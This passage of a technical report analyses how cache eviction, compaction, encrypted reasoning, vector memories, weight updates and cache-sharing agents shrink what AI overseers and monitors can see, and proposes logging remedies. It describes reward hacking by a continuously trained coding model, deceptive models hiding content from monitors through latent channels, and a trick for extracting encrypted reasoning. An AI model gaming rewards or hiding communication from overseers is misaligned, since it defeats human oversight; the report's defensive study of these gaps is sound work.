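Matched models would settle much of the dispute. A developer could train three models on the same data with the same reinforcement learning:

| Model | Layers stored | Times it runs them | Total depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Looped | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Deep | 80 | 1 | 80 |

The developer would save copies during pretraining and compare those with equal perplexity. If OpenAI's account is right, all three models should then have about the same no-CoT time horizon. If depth matters independently of perplexity, the looped and deep models should both beat the baseline. If the looped model also beats the deep one, loops do something that ordinary layers don't. Running the monitoring and controllability tests before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the decline comes from that stage.

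Researchers would also need to compare the models at equal training compute, since perplexity might fall faster in one design than in another. Only that comparison would show the full effect that overseers face when a developer adopts loops to get a better model for the same money.

Outsiders can train small versions of these models, but the results might not carry over to a model of Astra's size. Redwood Research proposes independent verification of opaque serial depth, which would show what Astra's architecture allows but not how much of the decline that architecture caused. OpenAI is in a better position to find out. It probably trained smaller models with and without loops before committing to the design, and if it kept them, it could run the no-CoT tests on them for a tiny fraction of what Astra cost.

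## Compressing and discarding an agent's context

Even when a model writes out all its reasoning, it may not be able to use that text for long. Developers often shrink or delete parts of an agent's context while it is working, mainly because the KV cache takes up scarce chip memory. A model with 60 layers, eight pairs of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each vector and two bytes per number needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes per token, or about 32 gigabytes for a context of 131,072 tokens. An 80-gigabyte chip could hold only two such contexts, even without the model's weights. The model must also reread the stored keys and values for every new token, so it slows down as the context grows. Another reason to shorten contexts is that response quality declines in long conversations, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

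The text of an agent's context takes up very little space, so a developer can free chip memory without deleting the logs. But an auditor can still draw the wrong conclusions from a complete log if it doesn't show which parts of the text the model could use when it acted.

### Evicting and quantizing cache entries

Quantizing the cache means storing each number with fewer bits. At four bits instead of 16, the 32-gigabyte cache shrinks to about eight gigabytes. The cache keeps a less precise entry for every token, so the transcript still shows which tokens the model could draw on. An auditor recomputing the activations has to apply the same rounding.

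Eviction deletes whole entries from the model's key-value cache. The StreamingLLM method keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. The log still contains the full text, but the model can no longer look up the evicted tokens.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction methods on two models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, a set of instructions that software can check, and evicted a growing share of each prompt's cache entries. Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. The models did not follow them, and nothing in the output indicated that an instruction was missing.

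The researchers then gave the models a system prompt containing a task instruction and an order not to reveal the prompt. When asked to repeat their instructions, the models mostly refused at low compression. At higher compression, they still followed the task instruction well but increasingly leaked it. Leakage fell at the highest compression because too little of the prompt was left to repeat.

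Part of the cause was that most of the methods kept a larger share of the task instruction than of the secrecy order. One fix was to protect the key words of the secrecy order from eviction. Another was to keep the same share of each instruction:

b₁ / n₁ = b₂ / n₂

Here n is the number of tokens in an instruction and b is the number whose entries remain. Both fixes improved every method's average result, but by very different amounts. On a score that equally weights following the task instruction and keeping it secret, equal eviction added about 0.2 for StreamingLLM and no more than 0.02 for H2O. The tests used small, older models and compressed fixed prompts rather than reasoning in progress, so the numbers may not carry over to a frontier agent.

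An auditor with the weights can usually work out which tokens were still in a model's cache by rerunning the logged tokens with the same eviction settings. Rounding differences could change some close eviction decisions, so a direct record would be more reliable. One bit per key-value pair would be enough to show what remained at a given moment. The record has to be this detailed, rather than a list of words, because a method may evict a token in one layer and keep it in another. In the 60-layer example, it would take 131,072 × 60 × 8 bits, or about eight megabytes.

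### Dropping old reasoning with Prefix Sliding

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps only its prefix, meaning the instructions and the task, and a window of the last few thousand tokens. The server drops the cache entries for everything in between. In September 2026, Kahn listed Prefix Sliding among the techniques that can destroy some or all of a model's chain of thought. The dropped tokens are gone from the model's working memory, but they can remain in the log. The model has already written them as ordinary text, so a server that saves tokens as they appear has the complete chain of thought.

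With a 100-token prefix and a 4,096-token window, the model holds at most 4,196 tokens. The 60-layer model would then need about one gigabyte of cache instead of 32, and each new token would take the same amount of computation however long the model had been reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues made existing models about three times as fast this way without retraining or loss of performance, but tested no model larger than seven billion parameters. If the method works on larger models, it could even help oversight, because developers have less reason to move reasoning into internal states when written reasoning takes less memory and computation.

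Dropped tokens can still influence the model indirectly. The model processed the oldest tokens in the window while it could still attend to earlier ones, so the keys and values it kept contain some information from the dropped text. In theory, this influence can reach back by the window size times the number of layers, or about 246,000 tokens in the example. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an estimate that in practice it reaches only about one and a half windows.

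One of their experiments suggests how much text an auditor would need. To save memory during training, they recomputed a model's predictions for its last 2,048 tokens, the size of its window, using only part of the preceding text. The predictions were clearly off when they supplied just those 2,048 tokens. Predictions from 8,192 tokens were about as accurate as those from the full 16,384. So an auditor with the weights, the prefix and the last few windows of text could closely reproduce the model's predictions. The auditor would also need to know the window size and where the prefix ended, which an ordinary transcript doesn't include.

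Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a new user message should join the prefix or eventually slide out of the window. They also warn that a long web page or file could fill the window and push out important content. If an instruction were pushed out, an overseer reading the full transcript might wrongly conclude that the agent had chosen to ignore it.

### Compaction into readable text

Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter version so that an agent can continue working. In Anthropic's version, Claude summarizes the older turns when the customer requests it or when the context reaches a set size. Customers can keep the latest turns word for word and write their own instructions for the summary. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing software, describes a similar method that keeps the system and input messages and summarizes the rest.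 An agent may retain different information in testing than in deployment if the compaction methods differ, so evaluators should report which method they used.

If the model continues from text alone, an auditor who has that text can see exactly what the model was given. For the same reason, Redwood Research counts this kind of compaction as leaving opaque serial depth unchanged. But the auditor needs the text the model actually received, which may differ from the customer's records. Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that its API, the interface through which customers' software uses the model, automatically drops every message before the summary, though the customer's own list may still contain those messages. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that can create a similar mismatch by letting customers set rules for clearing old tool results or reasoning before the prompt reaches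 Claude. To reconstruct such a prompt, an auditor needs the rules as well as the messages.

A summary's cache entries can also hold information that is missing from its text. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The server then deletes the block's cache entries but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it still had access to the block. When the researchers recomputed those entries from the summaries alone, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell by 15 percentage points. Someone who read only the summaries would therefore underestimate how much information the model could use. An auditor could recover the missing information by running the saved blocks and summaries through the model with the same deletions.

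### How often compaction loses a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), a separate study from the work on cache eviction, provides the best evidence on lost instructions. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. Software checked the agent's final tool call, so the main results didn't depend on another model's judgment. The study covered nine rules, seven models and 1,323 sessions, divided equally among seven conditions.

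No model broke the rule when the full rule was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they had never received the rule, they broke it in 47% of sessions. In a larger set of sessions that also included attempts to manipulate the summary, agents never broke the rule when it remained in the summary and broke it 38% of the time when it didn't.

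A separate test makes it unlikely that session length was the cause. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rules throughout a long, uncompressed context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left that rule out, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Whether an agent broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rules in 7–13% of sessions, while agents working from DeepSeek's or Claude's did so in 33–93%. GLM-5.1 broke them in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A developer that tests only the acting model could miss the problem.

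Violations rose most for company-specific rules such as a spending limit, from 0% to 50%. They rose only to 6% for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. In a smaller test, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. It had no effect on violations of rules in the system message, which the software kept intact.

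Chen deliberately used a tight word limit, so the 30% figure is probably too high for a developer that allows longer summaries. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction had the opposite effect, raising violations from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

The remedy is for the harness to keep a protected copy of each rule and insert it again after every compaction, which Chen calls pinning. This took only about 47 tokens per session and brought violations back to zero in the main experiment. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their original context. Pinning works only for rules that someone can write down. It also helps auditors, who can check for the rule in each prompt.

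A monitor can make up for some of these losses if it receives the rules separately. A monitor that reads only the agent's current context will lack the same rules the agent is missing.

### Compaction that customers can't read

OpenAI's current guide for customers describes an encrypted compaction item that carries forward earlier "state and reasoning" and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI describes a similar encrypted item in *Advanced API Usage* and tells customers not to modify it.

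According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction keeps user messages word for word and replaces the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. The current guide says only that some earlier items may remain. If the quoted rule still applies, compaction would hide instructions that the agent read in a file but not those that the user typed.

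How much oversight the developer loses depends on what the encryption protects. OpenAI can decrypt the item and read exactly what the model had if it contains text, but would have to interpret any internal vectors. The guide repeatedly calls the item a "summary" that the model produces, which suggests text, but it doesn't state the format. Other researchers have tried unreadable versions. Kontonis and colleagues describe methods that compress a passage into special "gist tokens" and then delete the original entries. These tokens have no readable meaning, so even the developer would have only the old transcript and a set of vectors. Longer-term memories stored as vectors raise the same problem.

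Customers should at least know when a compaction happened. Under Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction*, a draft standard for reporting these events to a user's software, agents are supposed to omit the summary if they have no unencrypted version to show. A log that follows the standard could therefore record the time of a compaction without the summary.

### Hidden reasoning and the reasons for it

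Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, give customers encrypted reasoning and, at most, a readable summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no summary by default, so customers who keep the default have no readable reasoning to log. Claude may also refuse to repeat its reasoning in its answer.

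Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of the model's reasoning that customers must send back so the model can continue where it left off. According to Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese guide to the same feature, every reasoning step has a signature, but the readable summary is optional and can be empty. Google's stated reason for returning the signatures is that they improve performance when the model uses tools.

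Anthropic encrypts the reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* reports that users could edit the conversation before an encrypted block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The API now checks that nothing before the block has changed. If something has, it returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the reasoning and continues. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to new accounts on several other models.

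On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic gives privacy as one reason, because reasoning can contain private information that isn't visible in a shared transcript.

These protections also hinder investigations. An investigator who receives a customer's transcript can't continue the session from an unlinked account with the original reasoning intact. The customer can't change one earlier message to see whether the agent would have acted differently, because the edit invalidates the reasoning that came after it. Customers who summarize old turns with their own software also lose the reasoning in the turns they keep. Anthropic's compaction can preserve that reasoning, which gives customers an incentive to use it instead.

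The losses described so far affect customers and outside investigators, since the developer can still read the reasoning. The developer can also lose evidence if it stores nothing under a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI tells customers who manage their own history that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to make requests faster. If that history is the customer's only log and OpenAI has stored nothing, dropping the old items deletes the last readable copy of the tool calls and results.

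Preventing distillation is a legitimate reason to withhold reasoning from the general public, but a weaker one for withholding it from a vetted investigator, who could read it under supervision, as METR did at OpenAI.

### A rule that vanishes at the third compaction

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to reorganize its customer records. The agent starts by reading a project file with instructions to make database changes only on a test copy, never on the live system. The session lasts two days and includes three compactions.

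| Point in the session | What the agent's context contains about the rule |
|---|---|
| Agent reads the project file | "Never change the live database. Use the test copy." |
| After the first compaction | The same two sentences |
| After the second | "Database changes so far made on the test copy." |
| After the third | Nothing |

The user then asks the agent to add a missing column to the customer table, and the agent changes the live database. In the full transcript, the rule appears near the top and the violation near the end, so the agent seems to have disobeyed. Its reasoning before the change doesn't mention the rule, but the agent could have ignored the rule or no longer had it in its context.

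A compaction log would settle this. For each compaction, it would contain the full context before and after, the time, the model and instructions that produced the summary, and the first request that used that summary. Comparing the entries would show that the second summary turned a prohibition into a progress note and the third removed the note. The company would then know to fix its harness, for example by pinning the rule, rather than blame the acting model. It could check the explanation by restoring the rule to the third summary and running the last request several times, as Chen did with GLM-5.1.

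If the compaction items were encrypted, the company's log would show three events but not which one lost the rule. The company could still send each saved item back to the model and ask which databases are off limits. OpenAI's guide has a similar example, in which a programmer compacts a conversation about a trip to Kyoto and then asks the model which city the trip is to. A single answer would be weak evidence, because the model might guess. But if the model consistently stated the rule when given the first item, mentioned only the test copy when given the second, and mentioned neither when given the third, the company would have good reason to ask the model's developer to decrypt all three.

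## Memories, updates and messages that are not text

Compaction affects one task at a time. Other designs would let unreadable state pass between tasks or between agents. A model could save vectors as memories, its weights could change during use, or agents could send each other the contents of their caches. Taylor and colleagues reported in May 2026 that current AI systems used text to store memories and communicate with other systems.

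### Memories stored as vectors

Chatbots and agents already remember things between sessions. In a typical design, software saves a short note, such as "The customer wants invoices in euros", and computes an embedding for it, a vector that represents its meaning. When a new request arrives, the software computes the request's embedding q and compares it with the embedding m of every saved note:

similarity = q·m / (|q| |m|)

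The system uses vectors to select the closest notes, then adds their text to the prompt. An overseer can therefore read exactly what the model was given from memory.

An opaque memory stores vectors instead of a text note. Redwood Research describes a model that saves some of its activations and uses them as inputs in later sessions. A developer could build this by saving the KV cache entries for a passage and loading them into the cache of a new session. For the 80-layer model in the first section, a 500-token memory would take about 164 megabytes, compared with roughly two kilobytes as text.

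Anyone can search a text file for a customer's name, compare two versions of it, or correct a false line. To do the same with memories stored as vectors, an overseer would need interpretability tools, which can't yet do these things reliably. A developer could delete a whole memory, but would find it hard to remove a single fact from one and prove the fact was gone. The vectors also work only with the model that produced them or a closely matched one, so an investigator would need such a model too.

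If a model made a memory by reading a logged text, an auditor with the weights can run the model on that text again and check that the vectors match. This becomes much harder when the model writes new memories after loading old ones. To rebuild a memory from session 200, the auditor might have to rebuild every earlier memory it depends on, back to the first session, and one missing log could make this impossible. Because new memories can build on old ones, opaque memory also puts no limit on opaque serial depth. If many agents share the memory, an error in it can spread to all of them.

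The simplest countermeasure is to keep memories in text. A developer that wants to store them as vectors could save each vector with its source text, the model version and a list of the older memories in use. This adds very little storage, but it shows what the model read rather than what it retained. Redwood Research considers opaque memory somewhat less concerning than a method like Coconut because the information feeds back into the model over a longer timescale. The gaps between sessions would at least give a developer time to run checks.

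No deployed frontier system is known to store its long-term memories as vectors, although the format of OpenAI's encrypted compaction items remains unknown.

### Training between tasks

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that memory features like ChatGPT's leave the model's weights unchanged. Online training changes the weights while customers are using the model.

The clearest deployed example is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Software on users' machines turns their interactions into a training signal. Cursor trains the model on this signal and releases a new version, or checkpoint, as often as every five hours. Cursor says it uses live interactions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's account of the system to March 2026.

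According to a summary of that account on daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often. The model also reportedly learned to issue broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The summary is secondhand, but it describes the kind of problem that an audit before release can't find, because the model learns the behavior after release.

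Composer is not a leading AI company's flagship model, and no such company is known to update its flagship continuously this way. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe weight changes after deployment as still under research. They expect such changes to cause unwanted shifts in behavior, mainly because one-off training already does. For example, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made one model more likely to mention goblins, and training on specific misbehavior has made models misbehave more broadly. They also warn that an attacker could gradually weaken a model's refusals with a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions. This evidence supports testing for drift, but it doesn't show how fast a continuously trained model would drift.

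If a company released a checkpoint every five hours, an audit that took two weeks would finish 67 checkpoints behind. An agent working for two days could run on ten different checkpoints, unless the server kept it on one, so the log would have to record which checkpoint handled each request. Redwood Research treats training between tasks as a process outside the AI system, so opaque serial depth doesn't measure these updates, and a model could have a low depth even if its audit was outdated.

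Versioned snapshots are essential because nobody can recreate a lost checkpoint by rerunning the training, which depends on random sampling and on how real users reacted. A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it every five hours would take about 3.5 petabytes a year. A large developer could manage that for one shared model, but if every customer had separately trained weights, it would probably have to save only the parts that changed. The developer would also want to keep the training data behind each update, which could conflict with promises to delete customers' data.

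Testing costs more than storage. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that evaluators should ideally test a system after every update, but that this is infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. A developer with one shared model could run a short test on every checkpoint and a full audit less often. Suppose a checkpoint starts to misbehave in one of every 1,000 scenarios. A test of 500 random scenarios has a 39% chance of catching it:

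1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the problem persists and each checkpoint gets 500 new scenarios, the chance of catching it rises to 92% after five checkpoints, or about a day. Short tests can catch lasting changes fairly soon, but some users will already have used the faulty versions. The developer also has to retest its monitors. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a monitor calibrated on the released checkpoint may raise false alarms about inputs the model has since learned to handle, and may miss new kinds of failure.

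### Training during a task

Test-time training updates the weights within a single task. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use it to make long texts cheaper to process. Their method, TTT-E2E, limits attention to a window of about 8,000 tokens. To retain older material, it trains the model on the text as it goes, in batches of about 1,000 tokens. The model predicts each token in the batch, the server measures the error, and one update changes the weights W:

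Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (1/b) × Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the prediction error on token t, ∇ℓₜ measures how a small change in each weight would affect that error, b is the number of tokens in the batch, and η sets the size of the step. The model processes the next batch with the new weights. A context of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 updates. When the model generates text, it also trains on its own output each time it fills a batch.

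The updates change only the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

A three-billion-parameter model built this way predicted text slightly better than one with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. But it was very bad at recalling exact details. It found a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Older text could still influence such a model after it had lost the exact words, so asking it what instructions it had received would be a poor way to find out what was affecting its behavior.

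The way TTT-E2E prepares the starting weights is more worrying than the update rule. Ordinary pretraining makes the weights good at predicting text as they are. TTT-E2E uses meta-learning, which runs the updates during training as well and adjusts the starting weights W₀ to reduce the average error along the way. With one update per token, for simplicity, the quantity it minimizes is:

L(W₀) = (1/T) × Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

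Each Wₜ₋₁ depends on W₀ through all the earlier updates, so training has to send corrections back through those updates. Tandon and colleagues tested the effect of this training on a small model that has no attention and can remember earlier tokens only through its weights. The updates helped only slightly when the model began with ordinary starting weights. With meta-learned starting weights, the same update rule brought the model almost to the level of full attention, because meta-learning had taught it to use weight changes as memory.

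Redwood Research argues that the same process could teach a model to store its own unwritten reasoning, since meta-learning rewards any stored information that helps later in the task. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, no sampled token blocks the corrections. This remains an argument about what training would encourage. The experiment shows that the weights can carry information about earlier text, but it does not show that they carry plans.

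TTT-E2E also has limits that Coconut lacks. It updates the weights only once per 1,000 tokens, and the stored information can return only to the last quarter of the layers. In a 24-layer model with 128 updates, the longest path would run through 24 + 128 × 6 = 792 layers, not counting the computation in the updates. With 1,000 Coconut steps, the longest path in the same model would run through 24,000 layers. Redwood Research likewise considers test-time training generally much less concerning than Coconut, but takes less account of meta-learned versions.

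An audit of a model that updates its weights as it works stays relevant longer if the server discards the updates after each task, because every task then begins with the audited weights. Auditors would still have to test the model deep into long tasks, after many updates. If the server carries the updates over to later tasks, the audit covers only the starting weights, and the current ones may be very different.

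An auditor can rebuild these weights after the fact, unlike Composer's checkpoints. The updates involve no random sampling, so the auditor needs only the starting weights, the exact tokens and the update settings. Rounding differences could build up over many updates, so occasional snapshots would help. In a 760-million-parameter version, the changing part has about 88 million numbers, or 176 megabytes at two bytes each. Saving it after all 128 updates would take about 23 gigabytes per task, which a developer could reduce by saving it only before consequential actions. Rebuilding or saving the weights would not make them readable to anyone.

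A later method, described in *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), leaves a more readable trace because the model selects the relevant passages of a long text and then trains only on those. An overseer could read a log of the selected passages to see what went into each update, but not what the model learned from it. The paper also cites evidence that test-time training can be a better use of computing power than writing more reasoning. If that holds for large models, developers will have a reason to replace some written reasoning with weight updates. No deployed frontier system is known to use test-time training.

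### Agents that exchange caches

When several agents work together, one usually writes a message token by token, which is slow, and the next reads it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, skip the writing by passing one model's KV cache to another. Both models read the same question. A small trained network F then combines the two caches, layer by layer:

new cacheₙ = receiver's cacheₙ + Fₙ(receiver's cacheₙ, sender's cache)

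The subscript n is the receiver's layer, and the cache being sent comes from the sender's matching layer. A learned switch can turn off the transfer for individual layers. The two original models don't change, and they can come from different families.

Accuracy was about 3 to 5 points higher on average with the cache than with text messages. In one pairing of models with about half a billion parameters each, the sender wrote 80 tokens per question when it used text and none when it used the cache, and total time fell from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds. A log of messages between these agents would be empty unless someone saved the vectors.

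In that design the sender only reads. LatentMAS, the method in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), also lets each agent reason in vectors before passing on its cache. It requires no training. One arrangement has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all running on the same model. The first three each take up to 80 latent steps. At each step, the agent feeds its top-layer vector back in, as Coconut does, after a fixed matrix converts the vector into something closer to an ordinary input. The next agent places the cache it receives before its own. Only the solver writes text.

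LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as the same agents exchanging text messages, and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens. Zou and colleagues also report average accuracy gains over text of 2.8% and 4.6% for two ways of arranging the agents. In their detailed results for the Qwen3 models, the gains are smaller, averaging about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, and text did better on several tests, so speed is a stronger reason than accuracy to adopt LatentMAS.

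*Think Before You Speak* (2026) averages the caches of two different-sized models without a trained network between them. The method works only if the caches have the same dimensions, and the paper tests it only on models that divide text into tokens in the same way. Still, someone running compatible open-weight models could use it to add a hidden channel between them without training anything.

All of these experiments used small research models, and no deployed frontier system is known to have agents that exchange caches instead of messages. If the agents in the Hugging Face attack had exchanged caches instead of text, the log might have recorded who contacted whom and when, but not what they communicated. Neither Cache-to-Cache nor the latent steps in LatentMAS involve random sampling, so OpenAI could have recomputed the vectors with complete inputs and the right weights, but it would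 still have had to interpret them.

### Whether a text copy shows what was passed on

One countermeasure is to have each agent write a text version of its message for the log. Zou and colleagues built a similar feature called debug mode. Each agent produces its latent thoughts and a separate text response from the same starting information. The next agent receives the latent thoughts, and people read the text.

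The refiner's text can help find mistakes. In one problem, a doll cost as much as three action figures, but the text added the price of a red car. The solver made the same error and got the wrong total. Zou and colleagues checked 100 such texts by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong.

These results show that the two versions tend to be right or wrong together, but they don't show that the versions have the same content. Two correct solutions to a grade-school math problem will agree on the answer. The cache could also contain something irrelevant to the answer, such as a request that another agent hide a failed test, and this check wouldn't reveal it. A deceptive model could give its overseers an innocent text copy, because the next agent doesn't depend on that copy.

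A stricter test would be to give the receiving agent only the text and see whether it behaves the same way. If its behavior changes, the cache probably carried something that the text left out. If its behavior stays the same, the text was sufficient for that task, though the cache might still have contained more. Writing a text copy of every message would use up much of the time that latent communication saves, but testing a random sample of messages would take much less time.

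The only copy certain to show everything passed through the channel is one that the receiver itself has to rely on. That means sending text and nothing else. Zou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B suggest what this would cost in accuracy:

| How the agents reason and communicate | GSM8K (math) | MBPP+ (coding) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning, caches | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
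| Latent reasoning, text messages | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Written reasoning, text messages | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |

The middle row overstates how much performance is lost by using text, because its agents could pass on only the last 128 tokens of what they wrote. Agents that reasoned and communicated in ordinary text scored within two points of LatentMAS on math and medicine and within about five points on coding, but took two to three times as long.

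## Tool calls grouped into one step

Developers can also reduce what overseers see without touching the model, by changing how its software handles tool calls. In the basic agent loop, the model makes one call at a time and reads each result before choosing the next. Every round takes another run of the model, so developers save time and tokens by grouping calls. There are four main ways to do this:

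- Parallel calls: the model writes several calls in one turn, and the harness returns all the results together.
- Programmatic calls: the model writes a program that makes the calls, and then reads only what the program prints.
- Server-side tools: the AI company runs the tools on its own servers, often many times within one customer request.
- Speculative calls: a faster model guesses what comes next, and the system starts the following call early. It discards the result if the guess was wrong.

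### How programs call tools

Parallel calls change the basic loop least. In *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, Navid (2025) had Claude identify which of eight engineers had overspent their travel budgets. Claude requested all eight expense reports in one turn, each with its own identifier, and received them together. The reports added about 49,000 tokens to Claude's context, so it could still read every line, but it couldn't react to one report before requesting the next.

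Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a method in which the model writes Python code that calls tools as functions. Anthropic runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment on its servers. When the code reaches a tool call, it pauses, and the server sends the call to the customer's harness. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the code instead of the model. The code can then filter the data or add it up, and only its final output enters the model's context. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes much the same method in JavaScript.

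Navid ran the expense task with and without a program. The program reduced total tokens from 110,473 to 15,919, but the time barely changed, from 35.38 to 34.88 seconds. Both versions took four requests to the model, because parallel calls had already removed most of the waiting.

Savings were smaller in Anthropic's broader tests. On a project management benchmark with 75 tools, programs reduced billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On customer service tasks with only one or two calls per turn, they raised costs by about 8%. A summary of Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, reports a reduction from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* reports a much larger reduction, 98.7%, for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools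 and data. That figure includes the tokens an agent saves by not loading descriptions of tools it doesn't need.

### Forty database calls

Suppose a company asks an agent which of its 40 largest customers have invoices more than 90 days overdue. The agent has to look up each customer in a database, and each lookup returns about 1,000 tokens.

| | One call at a time | 40 parallel calls | One program | One program, provider runs the tools |
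|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the model takes | 41 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chances to reason between calls | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls the customer's harness can block | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Results that enter the model's context | 40 | 40 | A summary only | A summary only |
| Results the customer's harness can log | 40 | 40 | 40 | Depends on the provider |

Single calls are expensive because the model's context includes all the earlier results on every turn. It contains one result on the second turn, two on the third, and 40 on the last:

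1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens

The server can reuse much of this computation, but parallel calls reduce the total to 40,000 tokens. A program might print a list of 200.

The company can keep a complete record of the calls even when a program makes them. Anthropic's server sends the harness each call with its arguments, its identifier and the identifier of the program that made it. The harness runs the lookup, so it also has the result. Navid's sample code already prints a line for each of these calls. If the company's log contains only the program and its summary, that is because nobody set the harness to save the rest. The company can't rely on the provider for a copy. Anthropic keeps sandbox data for up to 30 days, and OpenAI starts each program in a fresh environment that keeps nothing from the previous one.

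A full log of a program can be easier to check than a model's reasoning. An auditor with the code and all 40 results could rerun the program and see whether it prints the same summary, provided the code doesn't depend on the time, random numbers or the order in which results arrive.

The model doesn't run between the calls, so there is no reasoning there for a log to record, and no hidden vectors to decode as there are with latent reasoning. The model makes its decisions when it writes the code, and can still explain them at that point. Sheffield and colleagues count code as readable, so a program shouldn't add to opaque serial depth. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) outlines a research task in which Claude wrote four programs. Claude reasoned before, between and after the programs, but not between the searches inside them.

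For 40 identical lookups, most of the missing reasoning would have added nothing useful. But suppose customer 17's record includes a note that a court has frozen the account. A model that read the record might mention the note and ask what to do. A program that checks only dates and amounts would miss it, and the summary would list customer 17 like any other late payer. A second model could catch this by reading the results as they pass through the harness, although that would use some of the tokens the program saved.

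Keeping data away from the model also has advantages. Malicious instructions hidden in a customer record can't influence the model unless the program prints them for the model to read. Anthropic adds that the harness can replace names and email addresses with placeholders before the model sees them, and can enforce fixed rules about where data may go.

Developers also have less financial incentive for some of the more worrying uses. Programs save the most on repetitive lookups, where reasoning between calls matters least. If each call depends on the model's judgment of the previous result, the model has to run again anyway, and OpenAI recommends direct calls. The greater risk is that a developer trying to cut costs will encourage a model to replace its judgment with fixed rules in code.

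### Reviewing the code first

A program can also give overseers a complete plan before most of the work happens. When an agent makes single calls, a monitor approving the first lookup has little information about the fortieth. A reviewer reading the program can see that it looks up 40 customers, changes nothing and prints a list of names. *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a blog post commenting on Anthropic's post of the same title, proposes reviewing new tools written by a model before they run. The agent could then use approved tools freely within set limits.

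Review works well for short programs with known inputs, but it can fail when a program's behavior depends on data the reviewer hasn't seen. Suppose the agent writes a program that deletes every customer account with a balance of zero. The reviewer expects it to delete a handful, but the database also records missing balances as zero, so the program deletes 3,000. A reviewer could also miss problems if the program runs code it downloads, uses a saved function that has changed since it was approved, or calls another model to choose its next step. Even clear code may not show the agent's reason for running it.

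Customers can't review a hosted program before it starts, because they receive the code along with its first tool call. This matters less if the program can reach the outside world only through the customer's own tools. OpenAI's programs have no direct network access, for example, so a customer can hold the first call until someone has read the code. Developers that run the code on their own machines can review it before it starts.

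OpenAI recommends direct calls for actions that change data or need approval, to "preserve a clear authorization boundary". Navid recommends calling tools from a program when they are safe to run repeatedly without human oversight. Both companies let customers choose which tools a program may call. The company with the overdue invoices could let programs do lookups but require the agent to request each refund directly. Anthropic describes this setting as guidance for Claude, so the harness should also check where each call came from and refuse any that break the rule.

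### Order, failures and retries

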